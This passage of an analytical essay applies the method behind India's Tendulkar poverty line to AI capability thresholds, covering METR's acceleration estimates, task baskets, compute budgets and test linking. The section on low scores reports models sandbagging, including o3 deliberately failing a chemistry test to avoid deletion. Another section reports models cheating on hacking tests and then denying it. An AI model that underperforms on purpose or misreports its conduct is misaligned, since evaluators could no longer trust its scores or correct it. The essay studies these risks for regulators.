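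The result depends on the baseline. If the baseline runs from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Opus 4.5 instead, the models gained 23 points in 630 days, or 13.3 a year, and the ratio rises to about 3.3. Anterola and colleagues are right to insist on a fixed baseline period, because if the baseline kept moving forward, a company that sped up steadily might never exceed its own trend.

### How close companies are to the anchor

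The best evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures, which compare progress since October 2025 with the period from March 2024 to October 2025:

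| Estimate | Speed compared with before |
|---|---|
| Central estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95 percent confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers | 1.4 |

None of these is near five. It is much harder to say whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold of two. In a public report in August, it said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from an indicator in the private version of that report. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), judges it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed the early-warning threshold, but agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically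 accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has crossed the threshold. Anthropic has told investors that it may cross it imminently.

A difference of 0.03 is meaningless when the confidence interval is 1.3 wide. A regulator should therefore decide in advance what to do when the interval includes the line. For an early warning, it should probably treat the line as crossed unless the company can show otherwise, since a false alarm leads to little more than extra scrutiny.

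Progress can also speed up for reasons other than automation. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, 2026) found that on three of four measures, models trained to reason step by step improved about two to three times as fast as other models. That acceleration began in 2024 and probably owed little to AI doing research. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration and is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). If AI accounts for 80 percent of the extra 0.9, it alone would bring progress to about 1.7 times its normal speed. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the same figure.

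Anterola and colleagues argue that faster progress deserves a response whatever its cause, because it leaves less time to prepare for every other risk. That justifies precautions, but a regulator who wants to know whether AI is automating research still needs a breakdown of the causes. Outsiders can't check METR's breakdown, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Critics of the Tendulkar line, by contrast, could calculate their own poverty line from the household surveys.

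### Listing the tasks

The Tendulkar basket came from what people near the poverty line bought. The counterpart here is how AI researchers spend their working hours. A regulator could collect time records from several companies and choose tests for each kind of work. In an invented example, researchers spend 20 percent of their time planning experiments, 40 percent writing and debugging code, 25 percent running experiments and 15 percent interpreting the results.

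Some suitable tests exist. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 206 tasks in 11 fields, including software engineering and AI self-improvement. Epoch AI's Automation Reports use tasks that its staff do regularly, such as planning research projects.

Coding is the easiest of these activities to test because a program either works or doesn't, so a basket assembled from available benchmarks would contain too much coding. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training, though researchers reported "signs of life". The basket needs tasks of that kind even if every current model fails them, because a first success there would matter more than another gain in coding.

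### Fixing the computing budget

A test score is a poor measure of ability unless the computing budget is also known, just as a sum in rupees is a poor measure of living standards without prices. On the cyber range described earlier, a tenfold increase in tokens improved results by up to 59 percent. A gain of that size would raise a model's score from 40 to 64 percent, so the same model could fall below or above a 50 percent threshold depending only on its token budget.

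Time limits have a similar effect. In simulated runs of OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, OpenAI reported 72.6 percent for GPT-6 Astra at roughly 40 minutes per task and 65.7 percent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol at roughly 75 minutes. A tester who stopped every task after 40 minutes would probably find a gap larger than the 6.9 points between these scores.

A regulator could state the budget in tokens or in money, and the choice matters more each year. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Indian officials had to raise the rupee line regularly to keep its purchasing power constant, but a fixed dollar budget for an AI test buys more each year, so the test becomes easier to pass even if the best models gain no new abilities.

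For automated research, a money budget makes sense because companies will hand work to AI when it is cheap enough. Anthropic's threshold allows AI to cost up to five times as much as the staff it replaces. Suppose, for illustration, that a task takes a researcher 40 hours at $150 an hour, or $6,000. The budget is then $30,000, and a model that needs $39,000 to complete the task fails. A year later, if costs fall at the average rate, the same result costs $3,000 and the model passes. The regulator would be right to record the change, since the company can now afford to automate the task.

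Testers should also run the tasks with a fixed number of tokens, to see whether the models have improved or only become cheaper. If scores are still rising at the largest budget testers can afford, they are lower bounds, and a company with far more computing power could get higher scores.

CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* says that results vary with prompts, tools and the user's skill, and recommends testing again after any material change in performance. Testers would have to fix the number of attempts and the amount of human help in advance. They should let companies supply their best tools, because a company automating its own research will use them. After the recent escapes from test environments, CSIS also warns against making tests perfectly realistic. This constrains tests of AI research, because a realistic one would give a model computing power and the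 means to train other models.

### Combining the results

An average works for research speed, though it is a poor rule for the steps of an attack. In research, an hour saved on coding can go to planning, just as money saved on rice can go to school fees, so each task can be weighted by its share of working time.

Suppose people redo whatever the model gets wrong, and also spend a tenth of the original time checking its work. The human time left for each activity is then

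share of time × (1 − success rate + 0.1)

With invented success rates, the basket looks like this:

| Activity | Share of time | Success rate | Human time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning experiments | 20% | 30% | 16% |
| Writing and debugging code | 40% | 90% | 8% |
| Running experiments | 25% | 80% | 7.5% |
| Interpreting results | 15% | 40% | 10.5% |
| Total | 100% | | 42% |

Researchers need 42 percent of the time they used to, so they work about 2.4 times as fast (1/0.42). A 100 percent success rate in coding would raise this only to 2.6. Improving the success rate in planning from 30 to 60 percent would raise it to 2.8, although planning takes half as much of the researchers' time as coding.

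The calculation somewhat understates the speed-up because it keeps the old shares of time. Once code is quick to write, researchers will choose methods that need more of it. A Laspeyres price index has the same weakness because it keeps the old basket of goods when prices change.

Speeding up researchers speeds up AI progress by a smaller factor, because progress also depends on computing power. In Anthropic's example of a normal year, computing power triples and better algorithms give another threefold gain, which makes ninefold in total. A year at double speed would need two normal years' gain, or 81-fold. If computing power still only triples, algorithms have to contribute 27-fold, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress.

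Cotra then assumes that researchers' work and computing power for experiments matter equally in finding better algorithms. In that simple model, tripling the pace requires 3², or nine, times as much work from researchers. The same reasoning can be extended to the common threshold:

| Overall progress | Pace of algorithmic progress | Researchers' speed | Human time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times normal | 3 times | 9 times | 11% |
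| 5 times normal | 9 times | 81 times | 1.2% |

Cotra puts the speed-up of researchers at Anthropic at perhaps ten times, because discoveries get harder to find as progress accelerates. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times. Both figures are rough, but the 2.4 in the invented basket is far below either line.

If people spend a tenth of a task's original time checking the AI's work, they can become at most ten times as fast, even if the AI completes every task. That is enough for the lower line but far short of the upper one. In this simple model, a company could reach five times normal progress only after its staff had almost stopped checking what the AI did. That is a strong reason to require safeguards before the common threshold is reached.

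A regulator could set the lower line without this arithmetic by running the basket on the models Anthropic's researchers were using when METR measured about twice the normal pace, and setting the line at those models' score. The Tendulkar group did much the same when it converted a headcount of 25.7 percent into Rs 578.80. The reference should be the model in use during the speed-up, because the model released at the end could not have helped with the earlier work. No company is known to have reached five times normal progress, so the upper line has no reference model yet.

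The average also doesn't work if the threshold is that a model can completely replace human researchers. A model that can do everything except plan experiments still needs people, so a model would have to pass every part of the basket separately to reach this threshold.

### Checking the line against real work

We could test a basket set this way by checking whether other companies' progress also speeds up when their models reach the line, and whether models with high scores do well at work outside the basket. Matching the progress of the company used to set the basket wouldn't be a test, because the basket would already fit that company.

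Epoch AI has tried the second kind of check on its own index, the ECI. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, graded six recent models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of employees. The two models at the top of the ECI, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, had roughly equal scores on it, but Fable 5.2 averaged about 82 percent on the real work and GPT-6.2 Astra about 65 percent. A line at 75 percent on real work would therefore separate two models that a line on the index would put on the same side.

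The mix of skills may explain part of the gap. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that the earlier GPT-6 Astra beats Claude Fable 5.1 on the overall index by 166 to 164 but trails by 164 to 167 on software engineering. Its lead came from mathematics. Kan and colleagues likewise rank GPT-6.2 Astra first overall on their benchmark but call it bad at software engineering. A research basket that gave coding 40 percent of the weight would probably predict research performance better than a general index.

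Other faults had more to do with judgement. Hong found that the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble identifying the key findings. Benchmarks cover these planning and interpretation skills badly. The models also rated their own output above better work by people, so a regulator couldn't save money by having models grade the basket.

The result of such a check can change quickly. A month earlier, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, had found that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 65 percent, and the two models were also nearly level on the index. An evaluator who stopped there would have concluded that the index predicted real work well. Assuming the tasks and grading stayed the same, the next version of Claude gained 17 points and the next version of Astra gained none.

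This is useful evidence against relying on an index alone, but it comes from a few models and one small organization, Epoch AI. Epoch AI studies AI and doesn't train leading models, so its tasks only partly resemble those in the basket.

Company surveys that ask staff how much AI helps them are another outside check, but they have problems too. METR (2026) concluded that one such survey at Anthropic provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and people find it hard to answer such questions accurately. Even accurate answers would measure how fast researchers work, which is very different from how fast AI improves.

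Revenue is easier to measure. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports that leading AI companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Much of that acceleration came from Anthropic's growing share of the total, since it was smaller than OpenAI but grew about tenfold a year while OpenAI grew three- to fourfold. Suppose one company starts with revenue of 10 and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another starts with 1 and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, although neither company has sped up. A regulator should therefore compare each company's progress with its own past, as Anterola and colleagues do.

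### Keeping the basket current

There are three ways to update a basket, and they keep different things constant.

The simplest way to keep a basket current is to re-price it, as Indian officials did between surveys. Testers give the same tasks to each new model and record what it costs to complete them to the same standard. This works even after scores saturate, because the cost can keep falling. In Epoch AI's study of costs, the price of scoring 75 percent on a science test fell from about 30 cents a question to four hundredths of a cent in under 18 months, a 750-fold drop that was far larger than the average.

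But an unchanged basket goes out of date, as the one based on India's 1973–74 diet did. In the invented example, coding took 40 percent of researchers' time before AI and takes only 19 percent of the human time that remains (8 of 42). Planning has gone from 20 to 38 percent. A basket with the old weights would give models too much credit for further improvements in coding.

The opposite approach is to replace the basket with new tasks and new weights. METR did something like this in early 2026 when it revised the tasks behind its time horizon. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that the new version showed a faster trend than the old one. Partly for that reason, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. At the new rate, the time horizon would grow eightfold in a year instead of 4.5-fold. A regulator who replaced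 the tasks but kept the old baseline could mistake the effect of the revision for an acceleration in AI.

New weights can also hide past progress. Suppose the next model halves the human time the work still takes. Measured from today's working hours, researchers become 2 times as fast, which looks like a decline from the earlier speed-up of 2.4. The regulator has to multiply the two figures to get the total speed-up of 4.8.

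The remaining option is to link the old test to its replacement by giving both to some of the same models. The ECI does this with item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing. Epoch AI gives the formula for a mathematics index that it built in the same way and scaled to match the ECI. The chance that a model answers a question correctly is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. When ability equals difficulty, the model has a 50 percent chance of answering correctly. The mathematics index uses individual questions, while the ECI treats each benchmark as a single item with its own difficulty. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixed the mathematics scale by setting Claude Sonnet 3.5 at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

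An invented example shows how the link works. An old test has a difficulty of 130 and an a of 0.1. Models P and Q score 73 and 88 percent on it, which puts their abilities at 140 and 150. Both then take a new, harder test:

| Model | Ability | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 140 | 73% | 18% |
| Q | 150 | 88% | 38% |
| R | to be found | not taken | 73% |

Rearranging the formula gives ln(P/(1 − P)) = a(θ − b). On the new test, the left side is about −1.5 for model P and −0.5 for model Q. Model Q's ability is ten points higher, so a is 0.1 and the difficulty, b, is 155. Model R scores 73 percent, which makes the left side 1 and its ability 165.

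A line at 165 corresponds to 97 percent on the old test and 73 percent on the new one. The standard is the same, but the new test is much better at distinguishing models near the line. If each test has 50 tasks, a model ten points above the line would complete about one more task on the old test than a model at the line, and seven or eight more on the new one.

| Method | What stays constant | Main weakness |
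|---|---|---|
| Re-pricing | The tasks | They stop resembling real research |
| Replacing | Relevance to current work | The line may move without anyone noticing |
| Linking | The scale of ability | Errors build up with each link |

Testers need plenty of models to link two tests, and those models should score well away from both zero and the maximum on each test. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an online summary of Anthropic's method, the company's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, with few connections to the public data. Its scores are therefore not comparable with the public ones. If each link had an independent error of 1.5 points, four links in a row would have a combined error of about 3 points, equal to more than two months of progress at Anthropic's earlier rate.

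Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, makes the deeper objection that "five times faster" means something only if every point on the scale marks an equal improvement, just as degrees on a thermometer mark equal changes in temperature. No measure of AI ability has that property. If each point above 140 in the Mythos example were worth half as much as a point below it, the ranking of the models wouldn't change, but the ratio would fall from 2.66 to 1.33.

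Anterola and colleagues reply in part by citing evidence that the index's slope changes little when researchers use different benchmarks. That addresses a bad choice of tests, but not a scale that stretches or shrinks for all of them. Epoch AI's fourth measure, built from unusual machine-learning tasks, showed no acceleration, although it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The basket of working hours is less exposed to Lewis's objection because an hour is a fixed unit, but converting hours into progress requires other assumptions.

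A practical rule would use all three methods. Testers would rerun the existing tasks on every new leading model, and add a harder test linked to the same scale once the best models scored above about 80 percent. They would collect new time records every year and multiply the speed-ups together whenever the task weights changed. They would keep the same baseline period and the same models for fixing the scale.

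The schedule should also depend on the models, because the EU study's six-monthly review may be too slow for this risk. In August, even the most aggressive of Lifland and colleagues' forecasts gave less than a 4 percent chance that AI would be speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November. They now expect AI that can replace the best human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. A regulator that waits for public releases can also miss a change. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding Anthropic's recent internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. A regulator would therefore need to test models when a company starts using them for its own research, which may be months before anyone outside can try them.

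## Where does the comparison with poverty lines fail?

The comparison is weakest where the line has to be anchored to real cases. The Tendulkar group could study thousands of households near its line, but nobody has found an AI model that is at the edge of causing a catastrophe. A mistake about one model can also do far more harm than a mistake about one household, and a model's ability is harder to observe than a family's spending. Most of these problems have at least a partial remedy, and some remedies change where the AI threshold is set.

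### Few models and no catastrophe

The Tendulkar group averaged over many families, so one unusual household barely affected the result. Suppose education's share of the budget has a standard deviation of 6 percentage points across families. With 2,000 families near the line, the standard error of the average is 6/√2,000, or about 0.13 points. With the same standard deviation but only three AI models near a line, it would be about 3.5 points. The real error would be larger, because leading models are often successive versions of one another and so aren't independent.

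An official can visit families near a poverty line to see how they live and whether their children go to school. No AI model seems to have caused a catastrophe on the scale that the thresholds describe, so regulators can't compare models that have caused one with models that haven't. Critics faulted the Tendulkar group for taking its starting point from the line it replaced, but an AI regulator has no earlier threshold to start from.

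One reply is to set the threshold at an event well short of catastrophe. Anterola and colleagues base their lowest cyber threshold on the first models that completed a simulated attack on a company network. They report that OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) independently considered that point a meaningful threshold. This agreement is a decent substitute for the broad acceptance that India's urban poverty figure had, although completing a simulated attack is still far from causing a catastrophe.

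A regulator can also get a larger sample by studying people who use a model. In one study that CSIS describes, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. If 10 percent of the internet group succeeded, for example, about 34 percent of the AI group would have.

A protocol is much easier to write than to carry out. In a laboratory trial with 153 participants, models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether people completed a multistage task. But the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. If half the participants had AI and 10 percent of the others succeeded, the AI group would have needed a success rate of more than 20 percent for the difference to be significant. Trials like these come closer than any benchmark to measuring what a regulator wants to know,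 but they are slow, and the models they test soon go out of date.

### The cost of a mistake

When officials class a poor family as non-poor, the family may lose subsidised food. This can be serious, but the harm stays mostly within one household, and officials can correct the mistake later. A dangerous model that testers miss could harm a great many people. If its developer has published the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), the mistake is also permanent because, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out, nobody can recall them.

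A short calculation shows how this affects the line. Suppose testers think that a model has a probability p of being dangerous. Restricting a harmless model costs F, and failing to restrict a dangerous one costs M. The expected cost of restricting the model is (1 − p)F, and the expected cost of leaving it alone is pM. Restricting it is therefore cheaper when

p > F/(F + M) = 1/(1 + M/F)

If missing a dangerous model and restricting a safe one are equally harmful, the regulator should restrict a model when p, the probability that it is dangerous, is above 50 percent. If missing a dangerous model is 99 times as harmful as restricting a safe one, the cut-off falls to 1 percent.

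Researchers in other fields use the same rule. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) applies it to whether to offer a donated kidney in the normal order. Its main results assume that a miss is half as bad as a false alarm, so the cut-off rises to two-thirds. *A Hybrid Statistical Learning Framework for Capability-Based Decision Support in Manufacturing* (2026) applies the rule to approving a manufacturing process. If wrongly approving a process is 99 times as bad as wrongly rejecting it, a manager should approve it only when its probability of failure is at most 1 percent.

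To turn these probabilities into test scores, a regulator needs to know how likely a model with a given score is to be dangerous. Suppose, for illustration, that a model with score s is dangerous with probability 1/(1 + e^(−(s − 60)/5)), so a model that scores 60 has an even chance. The cut-off score is then 60 − 5 ln(M/F):

| Cost of a miss relative to a false alarm | Cut-off probability | Cut-off score |
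|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 63 |
| 1 | 50% | 60 |
| 9 | 10% | 49 |
| 99 | 1% | 37 |
| 999 | 0.1% | 25 |

Each tenfold increase in the relative harm of a miss lowers the line by about 11.5 points. The lower rows are the least reliable, because they depend on how often low-scoring models turn out to be dangerous, and nobody has good data on that.

Developers already reason somewhat like this, and have acted before concluding that a danger was more likely than not. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

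That a miss does more harm than a false alarm is therefore a reason to set the line low, not an argument against using a basket. But a line low enough to keep useful AI tools from defenders would also do harm. CSIS reports that after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the company used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days. And if a regulator treats the harm from a miss as unlimited, the cut-off falls to zero and every model is over the line. Someone has to estimate that harm, at least roughly, however uncomfortable that is.

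A regulator can keep F small by letting a low line trigger only more testing, and save restrictions on release for stronger evidence.

### What a low score means

A household survey records what families bought, whereas a tester has to draw out what a model can do, so a low score may only mean that the test was weak.

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, therefore treat test results as a lower bound. They arrange dangers on a single scale of severity and take the highest level that any test detects. How often testers miss something depends on the tests' sensitivity, k, which is the rate of detection per level of danger. If k is the same at every level, the chance of noticing that a model is d levels over a line is

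1 − e^(−kd)

With a sensitivity (k) of 1, testers notice 63 percent of models that are one level over the line and 95 percent of those that are three levels over. With a sensitivity of 0.5, they notice only 39 and 78 percent. A model that has barely crossed the line will almost always escape notice. For a model well up the scale, the tests understate the danger by about 1/k levels on average, so a regulator who knew k could lower the line to compensate. But k is hard to estimate, as Bova and colleagues acknowledge.

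McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured one source of weak tests. They gave six models far more tokens than usual and let them submit answers repeatedly:

| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Larger budget | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
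| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on mathematics varied widely between models and came from only 12 problems, so 11.7 is a rough figure. Still, the table shows that no single correction would work for a whole basket, since adding 12 points to every score would be about right for mathematics but far too much for medicine.

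Hacking tests are a particular worry because all ten models that took one set of exercises were still improving at the largest budget, 50 million tokens. Even their scores at that budget understate what they could do. Newer models also tend to make better use of large budgets. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while later ones mostly kept improving. A small fixed budget can therefore hide part of the progress a regulator is trying to detect.

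Scores can also be too high. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model tried to cheat on some hacking tests, for instance by searching the internet for solutions. Asking the models afterwards was unreliable, because they often didn't admit it or said it was allowed. AISI reviews the records of its published tests by hand to keep successful cheating out of the results. Bova and colleagues' formula doesn't account for cheating, since it assumes that a model always fails tests above its true level.

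Household surveys have a milder version of this problem, because measured consumption depends on the recall questions used. The Tendulkar group chose one set of questions and adjusted its poverty line to match. Standard test conditions would make AI scores comparable too, but an attacker isn't limited to the testers' budget.

The best reply is to test at several budgets, as McFadyen and colleagues recommend. A regulator could then apply the line at the largest budget a serious attacker could afford. Results at low budgets are also useful, because they show what people with little money could do.

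### Low scores on purpose

Families have a reason to misreport when benefits depend on their answers. In India's 2002 census of poor households, a family that reported less land or fewer clothes could improve its chances of getting a card for subsidised food. But the Tendulkar line came from a separate sample survey that did not decide any family's benefits. AI companies, by contrast, often run the tests that determine which safeguards they need.

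Hobbhahn and colleagues say a company can get a low score by weakening its model or by testing a capable model badly. They expect a company that weakens its model on one test to pick the test that lowers the total most. In their example formula, losing 10 points on GPQA-diamond lowers the total by 0.33, while losing 10 on HumanEval lowers it by 0.20. Companies that can see a basket's weights therefore know where a weakness would help them most. Detailed instructions largely prevent bad testing on question-and-answer benchmarks, but less so on tests of agents, where results depend on the tools a company supplies.

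The model itself may also underperform on purpose. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes experiments in which models scored lower than usual when researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* recounts a 2025 experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception. A hidden note in a chemistry test stated that high-scoring models would be deleted. OpenAI's o3 worked out the right answers and then deliberately submitted a failing result. Because the researchers supplied the motive, these experiments show that models can underperform on purpose but not how often they do so in ordinary tests.

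Psychologists can catch people who feign low ability by giving them a multiple-choice test. Someone who knows nothing should get about 25 of 100 four-option questions right by guessing. The chance of guessing 10 or fewer correctly is about 1 in 7,000, so a person who scores that low almost certainly knows the answers and is avoiding them.

This may not work on AI models. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) found that small language models instructed to underperform favoured certain answer positions instead of avoiding the right answers. If the right answers are evenly distributed, a model that always picks the same position scores 25 percent, the same as an honest guesser. A more careful model wouldn't need to score that badly, because 55 percent is low enough if the threshold is 60 percent.

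Testers have an advantage over survey staff because they can run the same model thousands of times under different conditions. If a model scores 85 percent when testers mention no consequences and 55 percent when they warn of restrictions, the higher score is the better estimate of its ability. Earlier work cited in *Below-Chance Blindness* also recovered hidden ability by injecting random noise into models. These methods will probably catch crude underperformance. They are less reassuring when a model recognises every version as a test, and models are getting better at telling tests from real use.

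Independent testing is a better way to deal with dishonest companies. A regulator with its own hidden tests and full access to a model wouldn't have to trust the developer's score, much as India's poverty estimates don't rely on what families tell the officials who hand out benefits.

### Access, safeguards and defences

A household's position relative to the poverty line depends on its own spending and on local prices, but the danger a model poses depends heavily on the resources of the people using it. CSIS compares a harmful outcome to a gate and an attacker's resources to a ladder, with AI adding some of the missing rungs. A model may explain how to enrich uranium, but a novice still has no centrifuges. The same explanation could help a state more if it already has trained staff and a civilian nuclear industry, because it is much closer to the gate.

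The harm from a model depends on how people can access it, even when the attackers are the same. Vetting customers reduces the harm, but Anterola and colleagues point out that publishing the weights can cause more harm than public access does, because users can copy the model, retrain it and remove its safeguards.

Accidents depend on circumstances too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three conditions for humans to lose control of an AI system: sufficient abilities, a tendency to use them harmfully, and a setting that gives the system the opportunity. A system with write access to a company's cloud servers has opportunities that a customer-service chatbot lacks, even if both use the same model.

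The Tendulkar method suggests a good solution to this problem. It used a different rupee line in each Indian state to represent the same standard of living. A regulator could similarly keep one limit on risk and set a separate capability threshold for each kind of release.

Suppose the limit is $1 billion of added harm a year. A model that scores 50 reaches that limit under public access, and the harm doubles with every 5 points. If vetting customers cuts the harm to one-eighth, a model offered only to vetted customers reaches the limit three doublings later, at 65. If publishing the weights doubles the harm compared with public access, an open model reaches the limit at 45. A model that scores 55 could be released to vetted customers but not to the public.

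India adjusted its poverty lines using price data, whereas the effects of vetting and safeguards are still mostly guesswork. AI thresholds would also need frequent revision, because attackers can switch to other models. AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, performed about as well on narrow hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February. On that comparison, restricting access to a closed model keeps its skills from the public for only about four months. Defenders can use the delay to fix their systems, but a regulator shouldn't assume the restriction will work after that.

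### Shortage and excess

A poverty line marks a shortage across many needs, whereas a model may cross a danger line through an excess of one ability. Suppose a model's danger scores in five fields are 10, 10, 10, 10 and 95. The median is 10 and the average is 27, but the 95 should worry a regulator. Bova and colleagues use the highest level detected because testers want to notice a dangerous ability as early as possible.

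Relying on the highest score makes false alarms more common. If a basket has 20 independent tests and each has a 2 percent chance of wrongly flagging a harmless model, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33 percent. One high score is enough for an early warning, but a regulator should confirm it with a fresh test before imposing expensive restrictions.

The objection is also weaker for dangers that require several abilities. To escape human control, an AI system would probably have to evade oversight, carry out long plans and stop people from intervening. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that it would need these abilities in combination. A basket suits that kind of danger. Unrelated dangers need separate baskets because there are no prices with which to combine their scores.

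A danger line also has less data around it than a poverty line. About a quarter of urban Indians were below the Tendulkar line, so the group had plenty of information on both sides. A danger line is usually near or beyond the capabilities of the best existing models, where there are few models to study and easy tests no longer help. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing money between tests for the most severe dangers and tests close to the current estimate of what models can do. A regulator who paid only for tests near the current level could miss a sudden jump.

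### Two meanings of "capability"

Amartya Sen uses "capability" to mean what a person is free to do and be. In one of his best-known examples, a person who is fasting may eat as little as a person who is starving, but the person who is fasting could choose to eat. In AI testing, a capability is a skill that a model shows on a task. The term implies nothing about freedom or a good life, and an increase in capability can be a reason for alarm.

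Sen's idea of capability applies more naturally to the people who use AI. CSIS asks what a model enables a particular person or group to accomplish, which is fairly close to what Sen meant by capability, except that he was concerned with things people have reason to value, and a regulator is concerned with attacks.

Sen also argued against judging people by their means alone. A disabled person may need more money than a healthy one to get around, so two people with equal incomes can have very different lives. Training compute is also a means, and how much skill developers get from it depends on their data and methods. Models can also gain skill from computing power used after training, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns may weaken thresholds based on training compute. McFadyen and colleagues, for example, found that models scored much higher on some tests when given more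 computing power, without any further training.

The resemblance doesn't go much further. Sen was arguing with people who treated income or goods as the right measure of how well off someone is. No regulator thinks that training compute matters in itself, and EU law treats it only as a first approximation. The case against compute thresholds therefore depends on how well compute predicts danger, and there would be no such case if it predicted danger perfectly.

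Sen's objection to measuring means also applies to the Tendulkar line, which measures spending, and Subramanian criticized the line on much the same grounds. A model's skill is also a means, because an attacker still needs access, materials and a target. If measuring only means is a reason to reject compute thresholds, it also counts against a basket of skills, though skills are a step closer to the harm.
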